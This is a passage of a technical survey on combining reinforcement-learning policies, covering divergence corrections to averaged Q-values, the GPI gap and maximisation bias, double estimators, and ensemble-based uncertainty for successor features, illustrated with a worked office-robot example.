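Since an overestimate costs something only if it changes a decision, Haarnoja and colleagues bounded the loss separately. The composed policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most D*, the fixed point of

D(s, a) ← γ · E[ C*(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′) ]

with a′ drawn from the composed policy. Since C* is already a discounted sum, this sums twice. If the divergence were the same number d in every state, then at γ = 0.9 C* would be 9d and D* would be 81d. Haarnoja and colleagues themselves call the bound likely quite loose. In the example, the same argument allows a loss of 0.43 at the start, whereas the real loss is about 0.02, counting reward and entropy together.

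The bound is useless for deterministic policies because any two that differ in a state have infinite divergence there. Haarnoja and colleagues infer that such policies are poorly suited to composition. But the error itself stays finite. Without the entropy bonus, for example, the average for driving to the junction would be 1.8 and the true value 0.9.

Their experiments also suggest that the inference is too strong. A simulated arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and, separately, to a given vertical one. The experimenters then added the Q-values so that the arm would push the cylinder to a given point. With components trained by soft Q-learning, the entropy-regularised method, the cylinder ended up an average of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from the three target points. With deterministic components, the averages were 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09.

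On a real robot arm, the researchers combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. In ten trials each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still succeeded in three trials, and the combined policy always succeeded. In both experiments, one behaviour could satisfy all the goals at once, and neither experiment measured the divergence, so they do not test whether it predicts failure.

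Entropy regularisation removes one of the false alarms from the previous section. When two corridors are equally good, an optimal entropy-regularised policy uses both equally often, so the divergence between two components trained for the same mail room would be zero.

### Learning the correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an equation. They define C as the fixed point of

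C(s, a) ← −α · γ · E[ log Σ π₁(a′|s′)ᵇ · π₂(a′|s′)¹⁻ᵇ · exp(−C(s′, a′)/α) ]

where the sum runs over the actions a′, and prove that the optimal value on the combined task is exactly Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a). Where Haarnoja and colleagues assume the worst case at every later step, this update gives more weight to actions that both components are likely to take and that lead to little further conflict. In the two-state example it yields 0.39, the actual overestimate.

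A neural network learns C from the transitions that the components collected during their own training. For each transition, the system draws a random b, computes the right-hand side from the two policies' action probabilities in the next state and the network's current estimate there, and moves the network's output towards the result. The update does not use rewards, so transitions collected on one task do not need reward labels for the other. The method requires an extra network for each pair of components, and estimation is harder with more than two components. A variant that needs less computation learns C only for b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other values of b.

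Hunt and colleagues compared plain averaging, an entropy-regularised version of GPI and the corrected average. They first tested these on an 8 × 8 grid with compatible goals (left and up), incompatible goals (left and right) and a pair of tasks they call "tricky". In the tricky case, each training task gives a reward of 1 in its own part of the bottom-left corner, and both give 0.75 in the top-right corner. When the two tasks are mixed evenly, the bottom-left rewards fall to 0.5 each and the top-right reward stays at 0.75, so the top right is the better destination, although neither component policy goes there. They then built similar tasks for simulated bodies.

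| Task | Plain averaging | GPI | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, left and up | good | often serves only one goal | good |
| Grid, left and right | does not commit to a direction | good | good |
| Grid, tricky | poor | poor | optimal |
| Point mass, tricky | poor | misses the shared reward | reaches the shared reward |
| Planar arm, tricky | mostly reaches one task's target | mostly reaches one task's target | best returns |
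| Four-legged "ant", tricky | misses the shared reward | almost always reaches it | almost always reaches it |
| Ant, incompatible goals | stops between the goals | good | good |

Of the three methods, only the corrected average did well throughout. GPI's results on the tricky tasks depended noticeably on α, and the continuous-control comparisons used three to five training runs per method. The tricky grid is a larger version of the two-state example. The components agree in many states and diverge strongly only in the bottom-left corner, so an alarm based on their disagreement in the current state could fail to go off until the agent had gone the wrong way. The learned C is already high for the actions that lead to that corner, but Hunt and colleagues used it to change the agent's behaviour and did not test it as an alarm.

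### Later work, and why GPI is different

According to *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a 2022 paper extended the learned correction from averages to arbitrary ways of combining tasks. Some combinations need no correction. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) derives one such combination for tasks whose rewards differ only in the states where an episode ends, provided that the new task combines those rewards in a particular way.

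Two papers from 2026 work in settings where the problem cannot arise. *Lever* (2026) adds weighted Q-values but keeps its main experiments at γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts and the correction is zero. *PoEM* (2026) treats a whole response to a prompt as a single action, so there is no later step on which the components could disagree. If every component is exactly optimal for its own reward and the new reward is a weighted sum of those rewards, the best policy is exactly proportional to the product of the component policies, each raised to the power of its weight (with a further factor for a shared reference policy unless the weights sum to one). A system that multiplied the probabilities word by word would have later steps and would in general need a correction.

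Differences between policies can also improve their combination. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) averages the outputs of robot policies, which all estimate the same target, and proves that some weighted average of two estimators is more accurate than either unless their errors are perfectly aligned. The differences there are errors that can cancel, whereas both components in the two-state example are exactly right about their own tasks.

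The divergence bound does not apply to GPI. Averaging values treats every component as if it will control the future, which is impossible when they disagree. GPI uses the highest value, which requires only that one component will control the future, so its guarantee holds however much the components disagree. On the grid, the left and right policies conflict far more than the left and up policies do, yet GPI handled left and right well and often served only one goal with left and up.

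## The gap between the highest and the average component value

The GPI gap measures how far the highest component value stands above the average, for one state and one action:

gap(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − (1/n) · Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

All the values are for the new task. The average is the expected return from following a component chosen at random, so the gap is the gain from picking the best one instead. A large gap can look like a warning, because the composed policy then relies on one estimate far above the others.

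### The gap with exact values

On action a of the coffee task, the office robot's component values are 8, 1 and 4, so the gap is 8 − 4.33 = 3.67. On the mixed task they are 4.5, 3 and 4, so the gap is 4.5 − 3.83 = 0.67. The composed policy is optimal on the coffee task, which has the larger gap, but may lose 1.5 on the mixed task.

The between-policy spread put these tasks in the same order, which was almost inevitable with so few components. For any n values, the gap lies between the spread divided by √(n−1) and the spread multiplied by √(n−1). With three components, that is between 0.71 and 1.41 times the spread. With 101, it is between 0.1 and 10 times the spread, so the two can differ a lot. The gap reaches the upper limit when one policy is excellent and the other hundred are equal, and the lower limit when one is useless and the other hundred are equal. The gap is therefore less sensitive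 than the spread to a few bad components, but harmless differences in skill still increase it.

The gap also doesn't show what matters most to a user, which is how much better the composed policy will be than its components. It compares only the best component with the average one. The GPI guarantee doesn't specify the size of this improvement either, as Alver and Precup point out.

### What noise adds

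Now suppose that each estimate is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The average over the library stays correct on average, but the maximum does not, because it tends to pick a component whose error happens to be positive. The expected gap then has two parts:

expected gap = (maxᵢ Qᵢ − average Qᵢ) + (E[highest estimate] − maxᵢ Qᵢ)

The first bracket is the real advantage of the best component. The second is the maximisation bias, which is never negative.

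If all the components have the same true value, the real advantage is zero and the whole gap is bias. With independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the expected gap is 0.56 for two policies, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Adding policies to such a library makes the composed policy look better without improving it.

The bias is smaller when one component is clearly the best, since errors then rarely change which estimate is highest. With errors of the same size, the robot's tasks give:

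| True values on a | Real advantage | Maximisation bias | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee task: 8, 1, 4 | 3.67 | 0.00 | 3.67 |
| Mixed task: 4.5, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| Three equal components: 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The bias is greatest where the expected gap is smallest. But an observer who sees a gap of 1.06 can't tell whether it comes from a real advantage or from estimation error, because errors with a standard deviation of 1.25 around three equal values produce the same gap on average.

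In some systems, engineers can choose how many policies the maximum covers. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses a single network for a continuum of policies, much as behavioural foundation models do. For a new task, the system samples more task vectors close to the fitted one and applies GPI to all the corresponding policies. Hansen and colleagues note that the result improves on those policies if the approximations are "reasonably accurate". Sampling more vectors takes little computation and adds more estimates to the maximum. But because the estimates come from one network, their errors are probably similar, and an error common to all of them cancels out of the gap. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the expected gap for ten equal policies falls from 1.54 to 0.49, although the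 highest value still includes the common error in full.

### Overestimation in Q-learning and the optimizer's curse

Researchers first studied this bias in the training of single policies. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens if the stored values contain errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, each update overestimates on average by

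γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is the worst case. If the best action is so far ahead that its error range does not overlap with the next one's, the overestimation is zero. With uniformly distributed errors, the bias also never exceeds ε, however many actions there are, whereas with normal errors it keeps growing slowly as actions are added.

In Q-learning the overestimate becomes part of the next target, so it can build up. Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near an obstacle. Even with the best of their six function approximators, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. One of the weaker ones often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

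*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a more extreme example. A roulette player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The highest estimate for a bet was therefore at most 4 cents above the average, although every bet was overvalued by more than $22. The gap no longer reveals the bias once training has built it into every estimate.

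A frozen library avoids part of this problem because the maximum over components is used only to choose actions and does not feed back into the estimates. The components' training may still have inflated those estimates. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning algorithms and notes that it can persist throughout training when a system updates its estimates from other imperfect estimates.

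The same effect occurs whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate. Lecture slides by Bhattacharyya connect Q-learning's bias with the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *Management Science* in 2006. A company that asks consultants to value several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect that project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average.

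This disappointment is larger than the maximisation bias because the chosen component may not be the best one. On the mixed task with errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 4.89 and the highest true value is 4.5, so the bias is 0.39. But the robot picks the best component, π1, only 59% of the time, and the component it picks is worth 4.22 on average. If it keeps following that component, it falls short of its prediction by 0.67 on average.

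The maximisation bias changes decisions when some actions have noisier estimates than others. Suppose the training data cover action a so well that all three components' estimates for it are exactly 5. The data barely cover action b, where every component is really worth 4.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate for b averages 5.35, and the rule wrongly picks b 67% of the time. With ten components, it would pick b 98% of the time. In this example a large gap is a correct warning, since the gap is zero on a and averages 0.85 on b. On the coffee task a much larger gap was harmless, so no single threshold works for both.

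### A GPI-based measure as a guide to training

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, read a large GPI-based difference as an opportunity. They wanted to decide which task vector an agent should train on next while it is still building its library. Their priority for a task w is

v_GPI(w) − maxᵢ vᵢ(w)

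where v is a policy's expected return from the starting states. This is the composed policy's value minus that of the best single component. The GPI gap subtracts the average component value from the highest, so it is a different quantity, and the two can point in opposite directions. On the coffee task π1 is already optimal, so the priority is zero while the gap is 3.67.

The priority is based on the fact that no policy can beat the optimum. If the composed policy earns 2 more than the best component on some task, that component must be at least 2 below the optimum, so training on that task could improve on it by at least 2. The 2022 method by Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva instead used an upper limit on the possible gain, which the 2023 paper describes as often far too optimistic.

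The algorithm only needs to search corner weights, because a known theorem shows that the best component's loss is greatest at one of them. A corner weight is either an extreme weighting or one at which the best component changes. Suppose the office robot always starts in the example state. π1 begins with a and has successor features (8, 1), and π2 begins with b and has (1, 7). Both are worth 4.23 at about w = (0.46, 0.54). π3 is worse than one of them at every weighting, so the algorithm would delete it. The gap between the highest and the average value of the two remaining policies is zero at this corner, yet the untrained policy from the earlier example, with successor features (5.5, 6.5), would earn 6.04 there. A gap based on policy values is bound to be small at corners where the best component changes, because two or more of the best policies are tied.

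Alegre and colleagues also proved that a component is optimal for the task if and only if the composed policy's value equals that component's value for every state and action. This resembles a test for optimality, but it requires exact values at every state. A difference of zero at the start is not enough, because a composed policy that never begins a detour that would increase its return earns no more than its components do.

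The same paper uses a second measure to choose which past experiences the agent should replay. It compares a component's current estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted highest value that any component estimates for the next state. Because the measure takes a maximum over noisy estimates, noise tends to raise the priority of an experience. This is less of a problem during training, because the agent then updates the estimate concerned, but the estimates in a frozen library stay fixed.

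In the 2023 experiments, the new method quickly brought the largest loss on any task close to zero in a treasure-hunting grid and in a mining task with three objectives. The 2022 method settled on a suboptimal library in the grid because it kept adding policies that were not yet optimal. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the new method also did better than an evolutionary algorithm that had ten times as much experience. These results support using the measure to plan training. Alegre and colleagues did not test whether it predicts failures in a finished library.

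### Three repairs

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy for overestimation in Q-learning, also works for a library of components. Engineers train two estimators, A and B, for each component on separate data. The system chooses the component with the highest A-value and reports that component's B-value. B's errors don't influence the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen component. In the roulette example, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate them.

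Van Hasselt proved that the method underestimates the highest true value whenever A might choose a component that is not the best. On the mixed task, its estimate averages 4.22, which is 0.28 below the highest true value. But the true value of the chosen component has the same average, so the estimate is unbiased for a user who wants to know what the robot will earn by following that component.

The repaired gap, which uses B for both the chosen component and the average, is about 3.66 on the coffee task, 0.39 on the mixed task and zero for three equal components. This removes the bias, but the gap is still largest on the coffee task, where the choice depends least on noise. The difference between the chosen component's A-value and B-value is a more useful warning. It averages 0.01 on the coffee task, 0.67 on the mixed task and 0.85 for equal components, so it rises as the choice depends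 more on noise. A single difference is very noisy, so this pattern appears only in an average over many states or tasks. The difference also compares two estimates of the same policy's value, so it measures within-policy disagreement and misses any error that A and B share.

As a related precaution, Alegre and colleagues trained on the smaller of two estimates for the hopper to keep the learning targets down. But when the agent acted, their GPI rule still took an ordinary maximum over the policies' values.

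**Subtracting the gap expected from noise.** If engineers know the size of the errors, they can subtract the gap that noise alone produces on average. For three components with errors of standard deviation 1, that gap is 0.85. Subtracting it removes too much unless the true values are equal. On the mixed task, the expected gap shrinks from 1.06 to 0.21, although the real advantage is 0.67. On the coffee task, the gap shrinks from 3.67 to 2.82, although noise added almost nothing. The result is best read as a cautious lower estimate of the real advantage.

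The correction also depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. For three equal components, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it from 0.85 to 0.27. A perfect correction would leave only the best component's real advantage, which is not evidence of extrapolation.

The system can record the highest component value at the start of each run and compare it with the discounted return it then collects. This check needs no second estimator, and it catches errors that all the estimators share as well as changes in the environment, such as the wet floor. Under the GPI guarantee, a consistent shortfall means that the estimates are wrong or the environment has changed.

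The absence of a shortfall does not show that the estimate was accurate, because the extra return from switching components later can hide an overestimate. A library without a suitable policy can also pass the test, because its estimates may correctly predict a poor result. If returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3, the robot must do the task about 80 times before a shortfall of 0.67 reaches twice its standard error.

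### Selecting among language models by Q-value

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same rule to language models. Its library is a set of existing models that other developers have tuned for different purposes, and the new task is defined by a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. The system writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every model proposes ten tokens. For each proposal, the system estimates the score the response would get if the same model wrote the rest, and subtracts a penalty if that model departs from a reference model. It then adds the token with the highest result to the response. With two models, the system takes the maximum of 20 estimates for every token, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

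Chakraborty and colleagues neither measure nor correct the maximisation bias. Their bound on the loss includes the distance between the target reward and the reward behind the closest model, and terms for divergence from the reference model, but no term for errors in the estimated Q-values. Their experiments compare the finished responses with those of other methods, but do not compare the Q-values used for selection with the scores that followed.

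The Q-value is calculated as if the chosen model will write everything that follows, although the system chooses again at the next token. The paper's appendix calls it a "crude proxy" for this reason. Ignoring later switches tends to make the estimates too low, while taking the maximum tends to make them too high, and the published results don't show which effect is larger.

The method can still choose well despite these errors. Average reward rose by a factor of up to 1.56. In seven setups with fairly small open models, GPT-4 rated the combined responses as equal or better in 50% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the setup and the rival method. Switching between two similar models gave poor results, while more diverse models raised the average reward. This would be expected if noise determines the choice between nearly equal models. But switching between similar models also has less potential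 benefit, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Chakraborty and colleagues could have checked for the bias with little extra work, since the system computes a predicted score at every token and the evaluation scores the finished response with the target reward.

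## Ensembles of successor-feature estimators

Measuring within-policy disagreement, the part of the spread that indicates estimation error, requires more than one estimator per component. An ensemble of ordinary value networks would need retraining for every new task, but an ensemble of successor-feature estimators needs training only once, after which a short calculation gives the disagreement on any later task.

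### From the features to the value

Take one component policy and K neural networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same recorded steps. For a step that leads from state s and action a to state s′, network k moves its output ψₖ(s, a) towards

φ + γ · ψₖ(s′, a′)

where φ holds the features of the step and a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. Each network uses its own prediction for s′, so disagreement spreads backwards. Suppose the data cover s well but contain no example of a′ in s′, and the predictions there have a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.9, the standard deviation at s is then 0.9, and one step earlier it is 0.81. If all the networks learned from one shared target instead, such as their average prediction, they would agree at s even though the policy is about to do something the data never show.

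Let ψ̄ be the average of the K outputs for one state and action. Their covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/K) · [ (ψ₁ − ψ̄)(ψ₁ − ψ̄)ᵀ + … + (ψ_K − ψ̄)(ψ_K − ψ̄)ᵀ ]

For the office robot this is a 2 × 2 table, with the variances of the coffee and mail estimates on the diagonal and their covariance in the other two places. On a task w, network k gives the value ψₖ · w, which differs from the average value by (ψₖ − ψ̄) · w. Squaring these differences and averaging them gives

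Var(Q) = wᵀ Σ w

With two features, this is the formula for the squared between-policy spread, applied to several estimates of one policy.

Suppose four networks estimate the successor features of π3, the policy that copies demonstrations, for action a. The true value is (4, 4).

| Estimate of ψ | Q for w = (1, 0) | Q for w = (0.5, 0.5) | Q for w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
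| (5, 3) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 5) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |

Here Σ has 0.5 in both diagonal places and −0.5 in the other two. On the coffee task only the first entry counts, and √0.5 = 0.71. On the mixed task the covariance cancels the variances exactly, and on a task that rewards coffee and penalises mail it adds to them. This could happen if the data showed clearly how many deliveries the policy makes but not of which kind. The networks would then be reliable on the mixed task and unreliable on the other two. (They could also all be wrong about the total by the same amount, which no measure of disagreement would reveal.)

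The 0.71 is harder to relate to the error of the value that the system uses, which is normally the average of the networks' estimates. If the estimates are like noisy measurements scattered around the true value, the average of four has half the error of a single one. If they are more like a sample of the values that the data allow, the true value is as uncertain as any one of them, and averaging does not help. Only a comparison with actual errors can show which interpretation is right.

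Unlike the components of a library, the K networks are a sample of those that the same training could have produced. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by K therefore underestimates the variance on average, by 20% for five networks. Dividing by K − 1 corrects this and raises the 0.71 to 0.82.

### Why the networks must share their features

All this assumes that the first number in every estimate means coffee and the second means mail. That is true when people choose the features, but many behavioural foundation models learn their own. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with a forward-backward model in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*. The backward part of such a model, B, assigns a feature vector to every state and action the agent might reach. The forward part, F(s, a, z), predicts the discounted sum of these vectors under the policy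 π_z, so F plays the role of ψ. The dot product of F and B approximates how often π_z will reach a given state and action, with later visits counting for less.

Training fixes only this dot product. If R is a rotation, then

Fᵀ B = (Fᵀ R)(R⁻¹ B)

so a model with both parts rotated describes exactly the same behaviour. For example, one model might represent coffee as (1, 0), mail as (0, 1) and the policy's future as F = (4, 4). A second model, turned by 90 degrees, represents coffee as (0, 1), mail as (−1, 0) and the future as (−4, 4). Both predict 4 coffees and 4 mails. But someone who multiplied both forward vectors by (1, 0) would get 4 and −4, a standard deviation of 4 between two models that agree about everything.

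If each model translated the reward into its own coordinates, comparing only the final values would work in this example, since each model would value coffee at 4. However, z also selects the policy. The vector (1, 0) means "fetch coffee" in the first model and "avoid mail" in the second, so the models' policies would have to match as well as their rewards for the comparison to make sense.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues avoid the problem by training several forward parts with one shared backward part, B. They also add a loss term that normalises the features in B, which prevents one part from growing while the other shrinks. That term alone would not prevent rotations, because rotated features are just as well normalised. Because B is shared, the ensemble no longer represents uncertainty about the features. They describe a full treatment of uncertainty in both parts as an open question.

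### What the exploration experiments tested

This ensemble was meant to collect better training data. The system samples many vectors z, computes the variance of the value of π_z across five forward networks, and runs the policy with the highest variance for 100 steps before choosing again. Data from that policy should reduce the uncertainty most.

On 15 tasks with simulated bodies and a maze, this method needed clearly fewer samples to learn than choosing z at random. The advantage was smaller for the "cheetah", where random choice already worked fairly well. The final scores were similar to or better than the original method's.

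Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about the features predicts uncertainty about the value. For one saved model from the maze, they compared the trace of the covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) with the variance of the value for many different z. The relation was weakly positive, with an R² of 0.18. In the robot example, the trace of Σ is 1 for every task, while the variance of the value is 0.5 on the coffee task and 0 on the mixed one. An alarm for a particular task should therefore use the projected variance, wᵀΣw, because the trace also includes uncertainty about features that have no weight in that task.

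The exploration results cannot confirm this, because a version that chose z by the trace scored about as well. They also do not show that either measure detects failures, because the experiments measured how well the finished models performed, not whether high disagreement coincided with large value errors or poor returns. Errors in the signal also matter less in exploration than in detecting failures, since sending the agent to a state the model has already learned only wastes some steps.

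### Uncertainty about the task vector

So far w has been exact. If the system infers it from observed rewards, an error in w also becomes an error in the value. Write the true successor features as ψ̄ plus an error and the true task vector as the estimate w̄ plus an error. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the product is

Var(Q) = w̄ᵀ Σ w̄ + ψ̄ᵀ Ω ψ̄ + tr(Σ Ω)

where Ω is the covariance matrix of the error in w and tr stands for the trace. The new middle term weights the uncertainty about each reward by how much of that feature the policy collects. The last term is usually small because it multiplies two errors.

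For ordinary linear regression, Ω is the variance of the reward noise times the inverse of the sum of φφᵀ over all samples. Suppose the robot's data contain 100 steps that delivered only coffee and 100 that delivered only mail, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each weight then has a standard error of 0.1. On the mixed task, the four networks for π3 agree perfectly, so the first term is zero. The middle term is 0.01 × (4² + 4²) = 0.32 and the last is 0.01. The value therefore has a standard deviation of 0.57, even though the networks agree.

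An error in w affects the values of all components at once. π1 has successor features (8, 1) on action a, so its estimated value on the mixed task is 0.5 higher than π3's. With the same error in w as before, the standard deviations of the two values are 0.81 and 0.57. Because the values share this error, the standard deviation of their difference depends on the difference of their successor features, (4, −3). It is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, whereas treating the values as independent would give 0.98. If the error in w is normally distributed, there is about a 16% chance that π3 is the better of the two.

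The features also need to vary separately in the samples. If the robot had mostly delivered coffee and mail together, regression would estimate the sum of the two weights accurately but not their difference. An error of 0.2 in the difference would change π1's estimated value by 0.7 and leave π3's unchanged, because π3 delivers equal amounts of coffee and mail.

How the system infers the task determines how large Ω is. If the reward lies in the span of the features, regression on noiseless labels and enough varied samples brings Ω to zero. Forward-backward models usually infer z by averaging r · B over samples instead, and this average varies from sample to sample even if every label is exact. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used 10,000 labelled samples for it, which brings the standard error down to 1% of the variation between single samples. Their variance formula treats z as known. That was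 reasonable during exploration, where the system picked z itself, but for an inferred reward it would leave out the middle term. (Changing z in such a model also changes the policy, which the formula above does not cover.)

Ω can be misleading if the reward lies outside the span of the features. Regression treats the part of the reward that the features cannot express as noise, which averages out with more samples. The estimated uncertainty about w therefore shrinks towards zero even though the system is optimising the wrong reward.

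*Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that also separates the two sources of error. The value error is at most the largest weight times the total error in ψ, plus the largest successor feature times the total error in w. The bound does not assume independence, but it also does not account for errors that cancel. Suppose the true successor features are (5, 3) and the estimate is (4, 4), while the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the estimate is (0.6, 0.6). The bound is 1.8, but the actual error is 0.8 because the two errors in ψ cancel.

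### The variance of returns

The expression wᵀΣw also appears in work on risk, where it means something else. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, wanted agents to avoid policies whose results vary a lot from run to run. They replaced the expected return with the entropic utility, (1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], where a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. For small β this is approximately

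ψ · w + (β/2) · wᵀ Σ_R w

Here Σ_R is the covariance matrix of the features that the policy actually collects in different runs.

Suppose π3 collects (5, 3) on half the days and (3, 5) on the other half, depending on when the coffee machine works. Its successor features are (4, 4), and with enough data every network in an ensemble would predict exactly that, so Σ would be zero. But the return on the coffee task has a standard deviation of 1. With β = −0.5, the approximation lowers the value from 4 to 3.75 (the exact utility is 3.76). More data would make the estimate of Σ_R more accurate without making it smaller.

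Conversely, in an office where every run is identical, Σ_R is zero, but networks trained on too little data may still disagree. A large Σ_R is therefore a reason for caution about outcomes, but only a large Σ suggests that the composed policy is relying on estimates the data do not support. A system that tracks both needs to record them separately, because a single number labeled "variance" could mean either.

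### Kalman filters and pessimistic ensembles

A Kalman filter can provide a covariance matrix without an ensemble. It keeps a running estimate and its covariance, and updates both after every observation. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Across Tasks Using Hybrid Model-Based Successor Feature Reinforcement Learning*, used one filter for the reward weights of each action and another for the matrix that predicts the next features from the current ones. They then computed the successor features from the second estimate by inverting a matrix.

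Malekzadeh and colleagues use the uncertainty as an exploration bonus. They start from a rule that adds the standard deviation of each action's Q-value to the Q-value, then replace the standard deviation with the trace of the two covariance matrices. This is simpler to compute, but the matrices vary by action and not by state, so an action's bonus is the same in every state at a given time and can't show which states are unfamiliar. A projected variance for the reward estimate, φᵀΠφ, where Π is the covariance matrix of the weights, would depend on the state.

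With a single filter of this kind and fixed noise levels, the covariance also depends only on which features the agent has seen, so a reward far from the prediction changes the estimate but does not increase the covariance. Running several filters with different assumptions would partly correct this, since disagreement between them adds to the combined covariance. The paper describes this extension but uses one filter for simplicity.

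Malekzadeh and colleagues compare their method with Successor Uncertainties, an earlier method that trains a single network for ψ, uses Bayesian regression to put a probability distribution on the reward weights, and acts on a value sampled from the resulting distribution. Its variance therefore contains only the middle term of the formula for an uncertain w, while that of an ensemble of forward networks contains only the first. When the experimenters moved a barrier, the agent with Successor Uncertainties kept heading for the old opening, because its uncertainty about rewards could not show that its successor features were out of date.

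Wang and colleagues use an ensemble to make value estimates pessimistic. Their system learns from a fixed dataset for one task, then trains on a new task with a different reward. It trains several networks for ψ, each with its own target and value network on top. The policy maximises the lowest of the resulting values. If five estimates are normally distributed around the same mean, the lowest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below it, so taking the minimum in effect penalises disagreement.

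The value networks are nonlinear, so wᵀΣw does not apply. One can still compute the variance of their outputs, but only after training them on the new task, so the method lacks the instant evaluation that a frozen library relies on. It did transfer well after practice. An agent that had learned to open a window reached an average return of 2,910 at closing it, against 572 and 175 for two rival methods, although its results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the disagreement could have predicted which runs would go badly.

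### One pair of networks instead of an ensemble

A library of n components with K networks each needs n × K networks. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, obtain a similar measure from two. The first, g, has random weights and never learns. The second, u, learns by ordinary value updates from an artificial reward:

r_g = g(s, a, z) − γ · g(s′, a′, z)

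Here z identifies the policy, and a′ is the action this policy takes in s′. The reward r_g is defined so that its correct value function is g, because r_g + γ · g(s′, a′, z) = g(s, a, z). If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can learn to match g. The squared difference (u − g)² therefore measures the uncertainty left by gaps in the data.

Suppose a policy passes through states s₁ and s₂ and then takes an action in s₃ that the data do not contain. With γ = 0.9 and the random values of g below, the artificial rewards are 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 in s₁ and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 in s₂. Since u has no data to learn from for the action in s₃, it keeps its random starting value there, say 0.5.

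| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃, untried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| u after training | 3.215 | 2.35 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 1.215 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

The difference of 1.5 carries back to earlier states, multiplied by 0.9 at each step, as disagreement does in an ensemble whose members use their own targets. If the data included the action in s₃ and the episode ended there, u would learn −1 for it, then 1 and 2 for the earlier states, and all the differences would vanish. An older method, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the output of a random one directly. Its prediction error would not be unusually high in s₁, because the data contain s₁, even though the policy is heading outside the data.

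Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the result is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble:

½ · E[(u − g)²] = Var(Q)

The expectation and variance are over random starting weights. In this limit, training applies a fixed linear operation to a network's starting function and adds a term that depends on the rewards. That term is the same for every ensemble member, so the variance comes only from the transformed starting function. The difference u − g is the result of applying the same operation to the difference between two independent starting functions. Its variance is twice as large, which explains the factor ½.

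The proof also assumes a fixed dataset, fixed policies, tiny training steps on all the data at once, and a condition on the data and the networks that keeps value learning from diverging. Real systems violate several of these assumptions. The experiments used small batches and networks 512 units wide, but the method still did about as well as a large ensemble at deciding which tasks an agent should decline.

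The theory has an awkward implication for the projected variance. In the same limit, different outputs of one network become independent. Applied to successor features, this would make Σ a single variance σ² times the identity matrix, so that

wᵀ Σ w = σ² · ‖w‖²

For a given policy, state and action, disagreement would depend on the length of the task vector but not on its direction. The perfect agreement on the robot's mixed task could then occur only by chance, in a small ensemble. If a real ensemble estimates some combinations of features better than others, the difference must come from something the theory leaves out, such as finite width, what the hidden layers learn, or training each network on different data.

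### How noisy a small ensemble is

The variance among a handful of networks is itself only an estimate. Zanger and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, the sample variance of M + 1 networks follows a scaled chi-squared distribution,

sample variance ~ (σ²/M) · χ²(M)

where σ² is the variance one would find with infinitely many networks. A χ²(M) variable has mean M and variance 2M. The sample variance therefore has mean σ² and a standard deviation of σ² · √(2/M). For five networks, M = 4 and √(2/4) = 0.71, so the estimate has a relative standard deviation of about 71%.

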